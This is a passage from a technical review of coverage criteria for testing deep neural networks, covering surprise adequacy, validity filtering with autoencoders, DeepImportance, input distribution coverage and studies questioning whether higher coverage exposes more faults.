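The paper measures the detector's success by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example above a random ordinary image. Random guessing would score 50%. On MNIST, detectors using the best layers reached 100% for several attacks. On CIFAR-10, distance-based surprise reached at most 94.53%, the figure highlighted in the paper's summary.

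The choice of layer matters a great deal. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| Score and layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, first pooling layer | 93.3 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| Likelihood, third pooling layer | 63.5 | 51.9 | 99.8 | 67.6 | 56.2 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 70.4 | 70.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Distance, all neurons | 76.8 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 89.0 | 92.8 |

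BIM-A and BIM-B are two variants of the same attack. In the third pooling layer, likelihood-based surprise detected one almost perfectly and the other hardly better than chance. A tester who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can't pick the right layer in advance. The last hidden layer, a common rule of thumb, was the best choice in only 17 of 57 cases, according to the 2023 article.

Adversarial examples can even have lower surprise than real data. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner examples tended to have lower likelihood-based surprise than the test images, and the ROC-AUC for separating the two was 37.96%, below the 50% expected by chance. A fuzzer that looked for high surprise in that layer would tend to move away from these examples.

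### The retraining gain of 77.5%

Kim, Feldt and Yoo also reported that choosing inputs by surprise can improve accuracy after retraining by up to 77.5%. They obtained this figure with the MNIST classifier and examples generated by FGSM (fast gradient sign method), an attack that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Before retraining, the network classified 11.65% of the FGSM examples correctly.

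They retrained it for five more epochs (passes through the data) with 100 adversarial images, and repeated this 20 times for each way of choosing the images. Average accuracy on the adversarial examples was 15.60% when the images came from the lowest quarter of the range of distance-based surprise, and 27.69% when they came from the whole range. That is a relative increase of 77.5%, but a difference of only 12 percentage points, and the network retrained with images from the whole range still got nearly three quarters of the examples wrong.

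The comparison also lacks a separate random-selection control. Drawing 100 images at random from the whole range is almost the same as drawing them from all the adversarial images, since it excludes only those that score above U. The result therefore shows that leaving out the more surprising images can do harm, but not that choosing images by surprise works better than choosing them at random.

The pattern was also inconsistent. With likelihood-based surprise on the same network and attack, the whole range gave 23.70% and the lowest quarter gave 25.81%. Across all networks, attacks and versions of surprise, the whole range did best in 13 of 23 cases.

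The 2023 article repeats the experiment and reports a smaller relative gain in the original case, 17.5% (from 24.57% to 28.86%). On a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, retraining sometimes lowered accuracy. Accuracy on BIM-A examples fell from 44.4% to about 40%, whichever range the images came from. The article cautions against using surprise alone to guide retraining, because an input can be unlike the training data without being the most useful one for improving the network.

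In the Hyundai study, Kim, Ju and colleagues added 1,675, 3,375 or 5,025 road images to a training set of 16,750, choosing them for high surprise, for low surprise or, as a control, at random. High-surprise images helped more than random ones when the team added 1,675, but the advantage faded as they added more. The team appears to have trained only one network on each set, so chance may explain some of these differences.

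### A hundred copies of the same network

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, re-examined the method on MNIST. They trained 100 networks of the same design, which differed only through the random elements of training, and tested how well surprise separated ordinary test images from two altered sets. One contained FGSM examples, and the other contained more realistic corruptions, such as changes in contrast. These are the ROC-AUC values, converted to percentages:

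| Altered images | Version | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Distance | 97.1 | 2.3 |
| FGSM | Likelihood | 92.4 | 8.1 |
| Corrupted | Distance | 83.5 | 1.4 |
| Corrupted | Likelihood | 77.9 | 3.7 |

This supports the original claim that surprise detects altered images. But detection was clearly worse for the realistic corruptions, which are probably closer to the inputs a deployed network will receive. The measure also doesn't account for whether the network classified an image correctly, so detecting an altered image counts as a success even if the image exposes no fault.

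Likelihood-based surprise varied considerably between networks designed and trained the same way, with ROC-AUC for FGSM examples ranging from 88.2% to 96.3%. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing it on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. That may suit a research comparison, but a company testing the one network it is about to release would still get scores that depend on that network's peculiarities.

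They also reviewed the 105 citations of the 2018 paper up to January 2021 and found that only 15 papers used surprise in an experiment. New methods that used it as a baseline outperformed it, but most of them served purposes other than coverage, such as choosing which inputs to test first.

### What it costs to compare with the training data

Computing distance-based surprise requires finding the nearest vectors among all the training data. For 10,000 test images and MNIST's 60,000 training images, a plain search computes about 600 million distances. Each test needs a lot of computation from the start, but the amount doesn't grow during a run, as it does with TensorFuzz's corpus.

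Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code to process inputs in batches, use several processor cores, and get a network's prediction and activations in one run instead of two. On a desktop computer, the time for the MNIST test set fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds, 33 times faster, with equivalent results. At those speeds, the time for a fuzzer to try a million mutants would fall from almost four hours to seven minutes. Likelihood-based surprise became faster on their laptop, from 10 seconds to 4, but not on the desktop.

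They also tried comparing inputs with only part of the training data, which they chose in three ways:

- at random;
- by taking the least surprising training inputs of each class first, to leave out noise and outliers;
- by dropping any training vector that lies within a small distance of one already chosen from the same class.

The last of these is very close to TensorFuzz's distance rule, applied to the training set. With a third of the data, random choice and the distance rule both reduced detection of FGSM examples by less than 1%, and taking the least surprising inputs reduced it by less than 2%. Random choice did slightly better than the others on corrupted images. It is also the simplest and fastest, so there seems little reason to use anything else.

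A fuzzer could save more computation by storing the denominator of the distance ratio. The denominator depends only on the training vector x_a, so the fuzzer needs to compute it only once for each training vector. With ten classes of equal size, this would avoid about nine tenths of the comparisons over a long fuzzing run.

The computation can still take too long on large datasets. Yuan and colleagues report that the distance-based version took over 12 hours to assess one ImageNet test set, while criteria that need only a small, fixed amount of computation per input took several minutes. With a million training images and 50,000 test images, a plain search needs about 50 billion comparisons. They left this version out of their ImageNet experiments.

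The Mahalanobis version avoids the search because it uses only each class's mean and covariance matrix. In the Hyundai study it processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 for the likelihood-based version, and the two ranked inputs almost identically. However, the covariance matrices take a lot of memory. For a layer of 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, they contain 4.2 billion numbers, or about 17 gigabytes at 32 bits each. For that reason, Yuan and colleagues did not use this version on ImageNet.

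Kim, Feldt and Yoo ran surprise adequacy on ImageNet for the 2023 article, using a single layer. It took more than four hours, 72% of which was spent running the training images through the network. With a tenth of the training data it took 27 minutes, but the ranking had a correlation of only 0.75 with the original. With 30% of the data the correlation was 0.96, which seems a better compromise.

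### Choosing which inputs to label

The most practical use so far has been deciding which inputs people should label. The Hyundai network assigns each pixel of a road photograph to a category such as lane, vehicle or road surface, and to check its output, someone has to mark the correct areas by hand. Kim, Ju and colleagues estimated that labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600 at public prices. They proposed labelling only the more surprising images and accepting the network's output for the rest.

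In its test, the company could have skipped the least surprising half of the images. For vehicles, lanes and road markers, fewer than 5% of the skipped images would have had a serious error, defined as the predicted and true areas overlapping by less than half of their combined area. The most surprising images often showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or bright headlights at night, so the engineers had an idea of what to film next.

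Recent studies also use surprise mainly to select tests. *MetaSel* (2025) includes all three versions as baselines for choosing tests for fine-tuned networks, which have been trained further for a particular task. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) includes them in a study of 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code, for example as vulnerable or safe. In that study, uncertainty measures, which use the model's output probabilities, were effective at finding failures early. Measures that use internal activations, including surprise, were more reliable for estimating a model's overall accuracy from a small sample.

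One explanation is that surprise misses a common kind of error. An input can closely resemble the training data and still fall between two classes, where the network easily picks the wrong one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, therefore combine two scores. The first is low when many training vectors of the predicted class lie near the input, much as in likelihood-based surprise. The second is high when another class fits the input almost as well. Compared with 23 other methods, including six versions of surprise, the combination was best at ranking misclassified inputs in 14 of 18 tests and second best in the other four.

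## Coverage of feature combinations, and the problem of unrealistic inputs

An image of random static can produce activations unlike those of any photograph. TensorFuzz's distance rule would then count it as new, and the fuzzer would keep it and mutate it into more static. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter can limit how much a mutant differs from its seed, but these limits don't guarantee a realistic image.

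Ordinary programs suffer less from this problem because they usually check their inputs first. An invalid input runs the code that checks it and reports the error, so it adds little coverage of the rest of the program. A neural network has no separate part for rejecting bad inputs, so static passes through the same neurons as a photograph. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) makes this comparison and measures how much the difference matters.

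### How many generated tests are invalid

Dola and colleagues ran three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on four classifiers for MNIST and four for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Like DeepXplore, DLFuzz uses gradients to raise neuron coverage, but it needs only one network. DeepConcolic searches for inputs that activate chosen neurons.

To judge validity, they trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the classifiers. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on digits usually rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly, so they counted a test as invalid if the autoencoder gave it too low a probability of being rebuilt. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated the test images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small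 pictures of clothes. This threshold misclassified fewer than 2% of the images in either set.

On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid. On MNIST, more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests were invalid when it covered part of the image with a rectangle, but fewer than 1% when it blacked out small patches. Between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's tests were invalid on three of the MNIST classifiers, and every DeepConcolic test was invalid.

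These invalid tests still counted toward coverage. On LeNet-1, 100 valid DeepXplore tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, 100 invalid ones covered 67.3%, and all 200 together covered 80.8%. Another 100 valid tests might also have raised the total, but neuron coverage did little to distinguish valid tests from invalid ones.

Across all generators, networks and four coverage criteria, invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of valid ones in 72% of 96 comparisons. This overstates the problem, because 32 of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. In the other 64, according to the published figures, invalid tests matched or exceeded valid ones 38 times (59%), including five cases where both groups scored zero.

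The share of tests counted as invalid also depends on the model used to check them. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a different kind of model that estimates how probable an image is. It rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests, although the autoencoder had accepted more than half of them for every classifier.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) points out that both checks also need a set of anomalies to fix the threshold. A threshold that separates digits from trousers may work poorly for judging whether a smudged 7 is still a 7. The 2022 study therefore compared automatic checks with human judgement. It also cites an earlier human assessment, in which tests that made a network fail were more likely to be invalid if the network was good. One possible reason is that a good network makes fewer mistakes on realistic inputs, so a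 generator has to move further away from them to find a mistake.

Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective and kept only failing tests above the validity threshold. On LeNet-1, this produced 29 valid tests from 200 starting images, compared with one from ordinary DeepXplore. Across all eight networks, the average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

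### DeepImportance: combinations of important neurons

A validity check can remove static, but the tester still needs a rule for which of the remaining inputs count as new. One option is to replace TensorFuzz's open-ended distance with a finite list of combinations. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, did this with DeepImportance, a tool that considers only the neurons that contribute most to the network's answers. It works in four steps:

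1. For each training input, take the score behind the network's answer and share it out backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron's share is proportional to its activation times the connecting weight.
2. Add up these shares over the training data, and keep the m neurons in the chosen layer with the highest totals.
3. Sort each of these neurons' training activations into clusters of similar values.
4. List every combination of one cluster per neuron. Assign each test to the combination with the nearest cluster centres, and report the share of combinations reached.

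In the first step, suppose a neuron has a score of 6 to pass back, and it received 2 from neuron A and 1 from neuron B. A then gets 4 and B gets 2, so the total is still 6.

For the third step, DeepImportance tries several numbers of clusters and picks the one with the best silhouette score. For each value, this score compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

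```
silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),  averaged over all values
```

With a = 1 and b = 4, a value scores 0.75. Scores near 1 indicate tight, well-separated clusters.

Suppose the two most important neurons respond to noses and to red. The first has clusters centred on 0 and 5, and the second has clusters centred on 0, 2 and 5, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 combinations:

| Input | Activations (nose, red) | Nearest combination | Coverage so far |
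|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | (4.6, 0.2) | (5, 0) | 1/6 |
| Red car | (0.3, 4.8) | (0, 5) | 2/6 |
| Another red car | (0.1, 5.4) | (0, 5) | 2/6 |
| Clown with a red nose | (5.1, 4.7) | (5, 5) | 3/6 |
| Random static | (2.7, 1.2) | (5, 2) | 4/6 |

The clown adds coverage even though earlier inputs had already reached each of its clusters separately. But the static adds coverage too, because DeepImportance assigns every input to some combination, even if the nearest one is far away.

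The list of combinations is fixed before testing, so coverage never falls, doesn't depend on the order of the tests and cannot exceed 100%. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of neurons. If each of the 84 neurons in LeNet-5's last hidden layer had two clusters, there would be 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵, combinations. Gerasimou and colleagues therefore used only four to twelve neurons. Six gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. The same kind of test suite covered 65.8% of the combinations on LeNet-4 with six neurons and 18.1% with ten.

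That suite contained the MNIST test images plus copies with noise on the 2% of pixels that mattered most to the answer. With noise on randomly chosen pixels instead, coverage with six neurons was 64.2%. Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that their criterion responds to meaningful differences between inputs. But the gap is small, and they used the same relevance method to choose both the important pixels and the neurons, so we should expect some extra response.

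They also added adversarial examples to the test images. On LeNet-4 with six neurons, coverage rose from 58.8% to between 62.8% and 66.5%, depending on the attack. Adding noisy images raised it to 62.0%. On average, though, the networks still classified 97.4% of such images correctly, so a rise of three or four points is weak evidence that the new tests expose faults.

These experiments scored finished test suites and did not use the criterion to guide a fuzzer. On LeNet-4, with six neurons and at most 486 combinations, a fuzzer that started from the MNIST test images could add at most about 200 inputs.

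### Input distribution coverage: combinations of input features

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) combines a finite list of feature combinations with a validity filter. It counts combinations of features in the inputs and doesn't use the tested network's activations. Researchers use the abbreviation IDC for both this criterion and DeepImportance's importance-driven coverage.

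The method comes from combinatorial testing of ordinary software. A program with ten settings and five values for each has 9,765,625 possible configurations, so testers often aim to cover every pair or triple of values instead. As the US standards agency NIST explains, they can measure this separately from which code the tests run. For a neural network, nobody has a list of settings, so Dola and colleagues obtain one from a variational autoencoder:

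1. Discard inputs that a detector judges to be unlike the training data.
2. Run the rest through the encoder. Each number it outputs is a latent feature, which may correspond to something recognisable, such as size or position, but doesn't have to.
3. Ignore latent features that barely vary between inputs.
4. Discard inputs whose latent features, taken together, lie unusually close to the centre of the distribution or unusually far from it.
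5. Divide each feature's range into intervals of equal probability.
6. Count the combinations of t intervals that the tests reach, and divide by the number possible.

The autoencoder's training pushes each latent feature towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester can therefore calculate the intervals in advance. With four intervals, the boundaries are at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. For k features with p intervals each:

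```
number of possible combinations ≤ C(k, t) · p^t
```

C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of k. The true number can be lower because the fourth step may rule out some combinations.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a set of simple images of squares, ellipses and hearts. They start with four tests, and the filter drops one that is completely black. With five features, four intervals per feature and t = 1, the remaining three images reach 11 of the 20 intervals, so coverage is 55%. With t = 2, each of the ten pairs of features would have 16 combinations of intervals, for a total of 160. Each image covers one combination per pair, so three images could cover at most 30, or 19%.

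The tester can also see which intervals are missing. Dola and colleagues chose two sets of latent values that contained all nine missing intervals, and the decoder turned them into images that completed the coverage. With TensorFuzz's count, the tester can't see what remains to be covered.

Most experiments used triples of features, with each feature's range divided into 20 intervals. One MNIST autoencoder had six useful features, which form 20 triples with 8,000 interval combinations each, or 160,000 in total. Each image covers one combination per triple, so full coverage would take at least 8,000 images. The 10,000 test images covered 59.3% of the combinations. The digits that lean left covered 36.3% alone, and the rest covered 32.8%, though each group was also smaller than the full set.

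An experiment on dSprites separated the effect of variety from that of the number of images more clearly. A suite containing shapes of two sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of shapes of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of shapes of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Variety raised coverage more than quantity in 585 of 750 such comparisons. The pattern did not hold for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn.

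The evidence linking coverage to faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each suite by adding images to the previous one, so neither number could fall. Suite size would have correlated with faults about as well.

The validity filter takes most of the computing time. The most selective autoencoder-based detector briefly retrains the encoder on each input to see how much the fit improves. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, this took 1.17 seconds per input, so a million mutants would take more than 13 days. Another detector, ODIN, took 0.09 seconds per input, or about 25 hours for a million.

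### What the percentage depends on

A finite list of feature combinations has a known maximum, which Kim and colleagues ask for and TensorFuzz's count lacks. Testers can therefore set a target percentage in advance. Guo and colleagues describe a testing loop that can end when coverage reaches such a target.

But the meaning of 80% coverage depends on how the tester made the list of combinations. For Fashion-MNIST, Dola and colleagues' autoencoders had between 4 and 15 useful features, so using triples and 20 intervals gives between 32,000 and 3.6 million combinations for the same collection of images. They chose 20 intervals partly to keep every test set below 80%, so that later experiments would have room to show an increase. DeepImportance's percentage similarly depends on the layer. With four neurons, the MNIST test images covered 33.9% of the combinations in LeNet-4's first layer and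 86.0% in its last hidden layer.

A team could still compare test suites if it kept the settings fixed. To use a coverage threshold to decide when to stop testing, it would need separate evidence that suites above the threshold miss few faults, and neither study provides this.

Input distribution coverage gives a test suite the same score for every network trained on the same data, so it can't guide a fuzzer towards behaviour specific to one network. DeepImportance uses the network's activations, but it also counts inputs that are random noise. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that criteria that use activations generally count valid and invalid inputs alike. The two criteria could be combined by filtering out invalid inputs and then counting clusters of important neurons, but neither study tried this.

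### Rare inputs that a filter may reject

A validity filter can discard inputs that a system will receive in use. In their main experiments, Dola and colleagues set the fourth step to keep 99.99% of the expected distribution. Even if the autoencoder matched reality perfectly, this setting would exclude one real input in 10,000. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the filter would discard one about every five and a half minutes on average, and the discarded pictures may be the ones most worth testing.

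Real autoencoders also make mistakes. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) warns that generative models mainly capture an image's larger features and easily filter out small pixel changes that should still count as valid. They can also accept invalid inputs. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to its own training images, which is why the 2021 study avoided testing on CIFAR-10.

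Even a perfect filter would reproduce the gaps in the training data. If a driving dataset contains no snow, a snowy road is out of distribution, even if snow is common where the car will be used. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) argues that adequate testing may therefore need some inputs from outside the training distribution.

Later work deliberately targets rare inputs. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) choose combinations of latent features and generate tests from them, with constraints that can direct the search to sparse parts of the distribution. Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that these tests reach 100% coverage. This approach helps with unusual combinations of familiar features,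 but a generative model trained on data without snow is unlikely to generate it.

Filtering is easier to justify if the deployed system uses the same filter. In their 2021 study, Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the network that returns an error for any input it judges out of distribution. Testers could then restrict the network's tests to inputs that the detector accepts, and test the detector on a wider range. If the car was supposed to handle snowy roads, rejecting one would count as a fault in the detector.

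## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

All the criteria so far rest on one assumption, that tests which exercise more of a network will expose more of its faults. Several groups have tested it since 2019, mostly with discouraging results. But the assumption combines three claims, and most of the studies test only one of them:

- Correlation: among finished test suites, those with higher coverage expose more faults.
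- Guidance: a fuzzer that uses coverage to decide what to keep finds more faults than the same fuzzer without it.
- Retraining: a network improves more when its developers retrain it on tests that add coverage than on other tests.

A criterion could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Neuron coverage can't distinguish between two suites once both have reached 100%, but it might still have helped a fuzzer before that point. A fuzzer might also find thousands of failing images that are so distorted that training on them doesn't improve the network.

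### Suite size and stand-ins for faults

Suite size alone can create a correlation between coverage and the number of failures found. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of images, and a tester draws random suites of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. The suites will contain about 2, 20 and 200 failures. Neuron coverage will also tend to rise with suite size, because each extra image may activate new neurons. Coverage and failures then rise together even if the newly activated neurons have nothing to do with the failures. The near-perfect correlations that Dola and colleagues reported for input distribution coverage have this weakness.

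Comparing suites of equal size rules out suite size as the reason for a difference in coverage. Guo and colleagues' survey lists nine studies that added failing inputs to a suite and checked whether coverage rose, but only five that kept the size fixed and varied the share of failing inputs.

The failing inputs are often adversarial examples, because natural failures are scarce. A LeNet-5 that is 98.9% accurate gets only about 110 of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong, while an attack can turn most of the 10,000 into failures. But an attack also changes activations in ways unrelated to the wrong answer. If a suite of adversarial examples has higher coverage than the original images, a suite of equally altered images that the network still classifies correctly might too.

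*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper based on preliminary experiments, argues that adversarial examples and natural failures are also distributed very differently. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide a network's activations into many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while the available natural images are very sparse. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) summarise the argument: the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural failures.

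With k = 1,000, k-multisection coverage divides the ranges of LeNet-5's 268 neurons into 268,000 sections. If nearly all of these contain adversarial examples, a tester can find plenty of them without reaching a new section, and a covered section may contain many more. The 110 natural failures can hit at most 110 × 268 = 29,480 sections, or 11% of the total. A fuzzer raises its coverage when it first reaches any of the other sections, even though none of them contains a known natural failure.

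The 2019 paper also compared sets of natural images and found no correlation between a set's coverage and the number of images in it that the network misclassified. This is the most direct test of the claimed correlation, because the failures occurred on natural images. There were few such failures, though, so a weak correlation would be hard to detect.

### One hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied robustness, or how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from four families of image classifiers. They then attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on each attack's adversarial examples, which gave another 75 networks. They measured neuron coverage, DeepGauge's five criteria and two versions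 of surprise adequacy. The study took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

They measured robustness in two ways. The global Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's outputs can change when its inputs change, and it depends only on the weights. For a fully connected layer, it is the largest total of the absolute values of any neuron's incoming weights. For a simple chain of layers, it is the product of the layers' constants. In the small car-and-face network, the hidden neurons have totals of 3 and 2 and the logits have totals of 1 and 2, so the constant is 3 × 2 = 6. If neither input number changes by more than 0.1, neither logit can change by more than 0.6. A lower constant suggests a more robust network. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input can move before its classification could change, so a higher score is better.

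Dong and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare coverage with robustness. This is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. If there are no ties, a correlation of −0.2 means that the network with higher coverage is more robust in 40% of pairs and less robust in 60%.

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a criterion and robustness was for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10, and it was weak.

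Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test images through every network trained on a given dataset, so they compared networks, not test suites. Their result shows that a network isn't more robust just because the standard images activate more of its neurons. A tester with one network and two suites needs to know which suite will expose more faults, and a criterion could be a good guide to that even if it doesn't correlate with robustness across networks.

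Their second analysis is more relevant because it concerns retraining. They added each attack's examples to the test images, recorded how much coverage rose, and compared this with the change in robustness after retraining on examples from the same attack. The only significant correlation was for top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, where a larger rise in coverage went with a worse change in the CLEVER score.

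Dong and colleagues suggest a reason that has more to do with retraining than with coverage. Fixing a bug in an ordinary program removes it and leaves most of the code alone, but retraining can change every weight, which in effect produces a new network. A good set of tests might then fail to improve a network because retraining is a poor way to use them. They also found that correlations in the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite sign from those in the LeNet and VGG families. Their main analysis pools the families, which could hide relationships within each one.

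### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues controlled for suite size by giving every test suite 100 images, with all classes equally represented at the start. They made 2,095 suites for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks.

They also raised neuron coverage deliberately, where earlier studies had mostly recorded whatever coverage an attack happened to produce. They used two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and PGD (projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the network's error). To each they added a term that rewards even activations. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search minimises:

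```
a · (attack loss)  +  (size of the change)  +  w · (unevenness of the activations)
```

The attack loss is low when the network gets the image wrong. Unevenness measures how far each layer's activations are from being equal, so reducing it activates previously inactive neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the weight w from 0 to 100,000. At a threshold of 0.2, the altered suites had on average 17% more neuron coverage, in relative terms, than the original images.

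They then correlated coverage with three properties of each suite. Defect detection was the share of images that the network got wrong. Naturalness came from two automatic scores that researchers use to judge computer-generated images. Output impartiality measured how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes:

```
impartiality = −(sum of p_c · log p_c over all classes c) / log(number of classes)
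```

Here p_c is the share of predictions that go to class c. If 100 predictions are spread equally over ten classes, impartiality is 1. If they all fall into two of the ten, half in each, it is 0.30. For each property, Harel-Canada and colleagues report 64 results:

| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
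| Output impartiality | 3 | 21 |

The loss of naturalness is perhaps the least surprising result. An ordinary image activates some neurons strongly and others hardly at all, so an image that activates all of them about equally is unlikely to look ordinary. Harel-Canada and colleagues' explanation for the cases where impartiality fell is that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed images towards those classes.

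The evidence on defects is weaker than "2 out of 64" suggests. Harel-Canada and colleagues count a correlation as strong only if it is at least 0.7. For ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, which they class as moderate and so do not count as support. In another eight of the 64 cases, no correlation could be calculated, perhaps because the attack always succeeded. At thresholds above zero, the average correlation for each attack was between −0.08 and 0.09. This looks more like no general relationship than a harmful one, although the paper's abstract says that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected".

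Harel-Canada and colleagues also report that the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% at w = 0 to 53% at w = 1 and 35% at w = 100,000. I would expect a similar drop from adding any extra goal, so we can't use the falling rate to decide between the two explanations.

The result could mean that images with high coverage are worse at exposing faults, or that a search with two goals makes less progress on each. An attack that also had to make every image greener would probably succeed less often too, but that wouldn't show that green images are bad tests. The result still counts against making neuron coverage a goal of the search, which is what Harel-Canada and colleagues mainly warn against. They say explicitly that they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

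### Fuzzing with and without coverage

Testing the guidance claim requires two fuzzers that differ only in whether they use coverage. Such comparisons are fairly rare. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed, eight examine the effect of coverage guidance on test generation, while 29 report the coverage of the generated tests as a result in itself. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it, but it changes images by following a gradient and doesn't keep a corpus. TensorFuzz's comparison with random search doesn't isolate the effect of the distance rule.

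Reporting coverage as a result is circular when the tool was built to raise coverage. DeepSmartFuzzer, by Demir and colleagues, is a clear example. It treats mutation as a game in which one move picks one of nine regions of the image and the next changes that region's contrast or brightness, or blurs it. The reward is the rise in coverage. The program tries many sequences of moves, explores the promising ones further, and adds the batch of images that raises coverage most to the test set.

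Demir and colleagues compared it with TensorFuzz and their own reimplementation of DeepHunter. They aimed for about 1,000 new inputs from each tool and measured how much coverage these added. On LeNet-1, the averages over three runs were:

| Criterion | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DeepSmartFuzzer | Adversarial share of DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | 2.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.9 points | 17.4% |
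| Neuron boundary | 35.4 points | 0 | 41.7 points | 5.9% |
| Strong neuron activation | 41.7 points | 0 | 42.4 points | 5.9% |
| Distance rule | 29 vectors | 0.3 vectors | 205 vectors | 17.9% |

DeepSmartFuzzer adds the most coverage under every criterion in the table. But it tries many mutations and keeps whichever adds the most coverage, so the result mainly shows that its search works. It would show that the tests are better only if higher coverage meant more faults, which is the assumption in question. Demir and colleagues give the adversarial share only for their own tool, so we can't tell from their figures whether it finds more faults than the other two.

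Their figures give a reason to doubt that higher coverage finds more faults. When boundary coverage rose by 42 points, 6% of the inputs were adversarial, while 17% were when k-multisection coverage rose by 3 points. Points on different criteria aren't comparable, but a large gain in coverage evidently doesn't guarantee many failures.

The comparison with TensorFuzz is also uneven. In the table, TensorFuzz came near 1,000 inputs only under k-multisection coverage. Under the other three criteria, it added at most one input before reaching a two-hour limit.

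The 2026 paper *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* still uses neuron coverage to guide its fuzzer. The fuzzer keeps a mutant that activates a new neuron or changes the network's answer, and it gives a changed answer ten times as much weight as a new neuron when choosing what to mutate next. By default, half of its mutation steps are gradient attacks, which don't need coverage.

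Its baseline is a version of the same fuzzer that handles one input at a time and uses a fixed step size. Both versions use neuron coverage with the same threshold, and no run omits coverage. The experiments therefore measure the effect of batching and adjustable steps, but not the effect of coverage. On a set of traffic-sign networks, both versions reached 100% neuron coverage, but the batch version found 73,316 failing inputs and the baseline found 19,229. The paper calls neuron coverage a coarse measure that need not correlate with finding failures.

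Those counts also show why the number of failing inputs is a poor measure of faults. The batch version tried about 407 inputs a second for a minute on each of three networks, or roughly 73,300 in total, so nearly every input seems to have counted as a failure. All of these inputs came from at most 45 starting images, 14 or 15 per network. Once the fuzzer has one failing image, small changes to it will usually produce more, and thousands of these may share a single cause.

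### Retraining on tests that add coverage

In 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues studied what happens when developers retrain a network on DeepHunter's tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure and reports a replication. Yan and colleagues split the training data into parts and mutated the images in each. They kept the mutants that the network got wrong and that raised coverage, and added them to the training data one part at a time. Each new training set was larger than the one before and had at least as much coverage. They then retrained the original network on each set.

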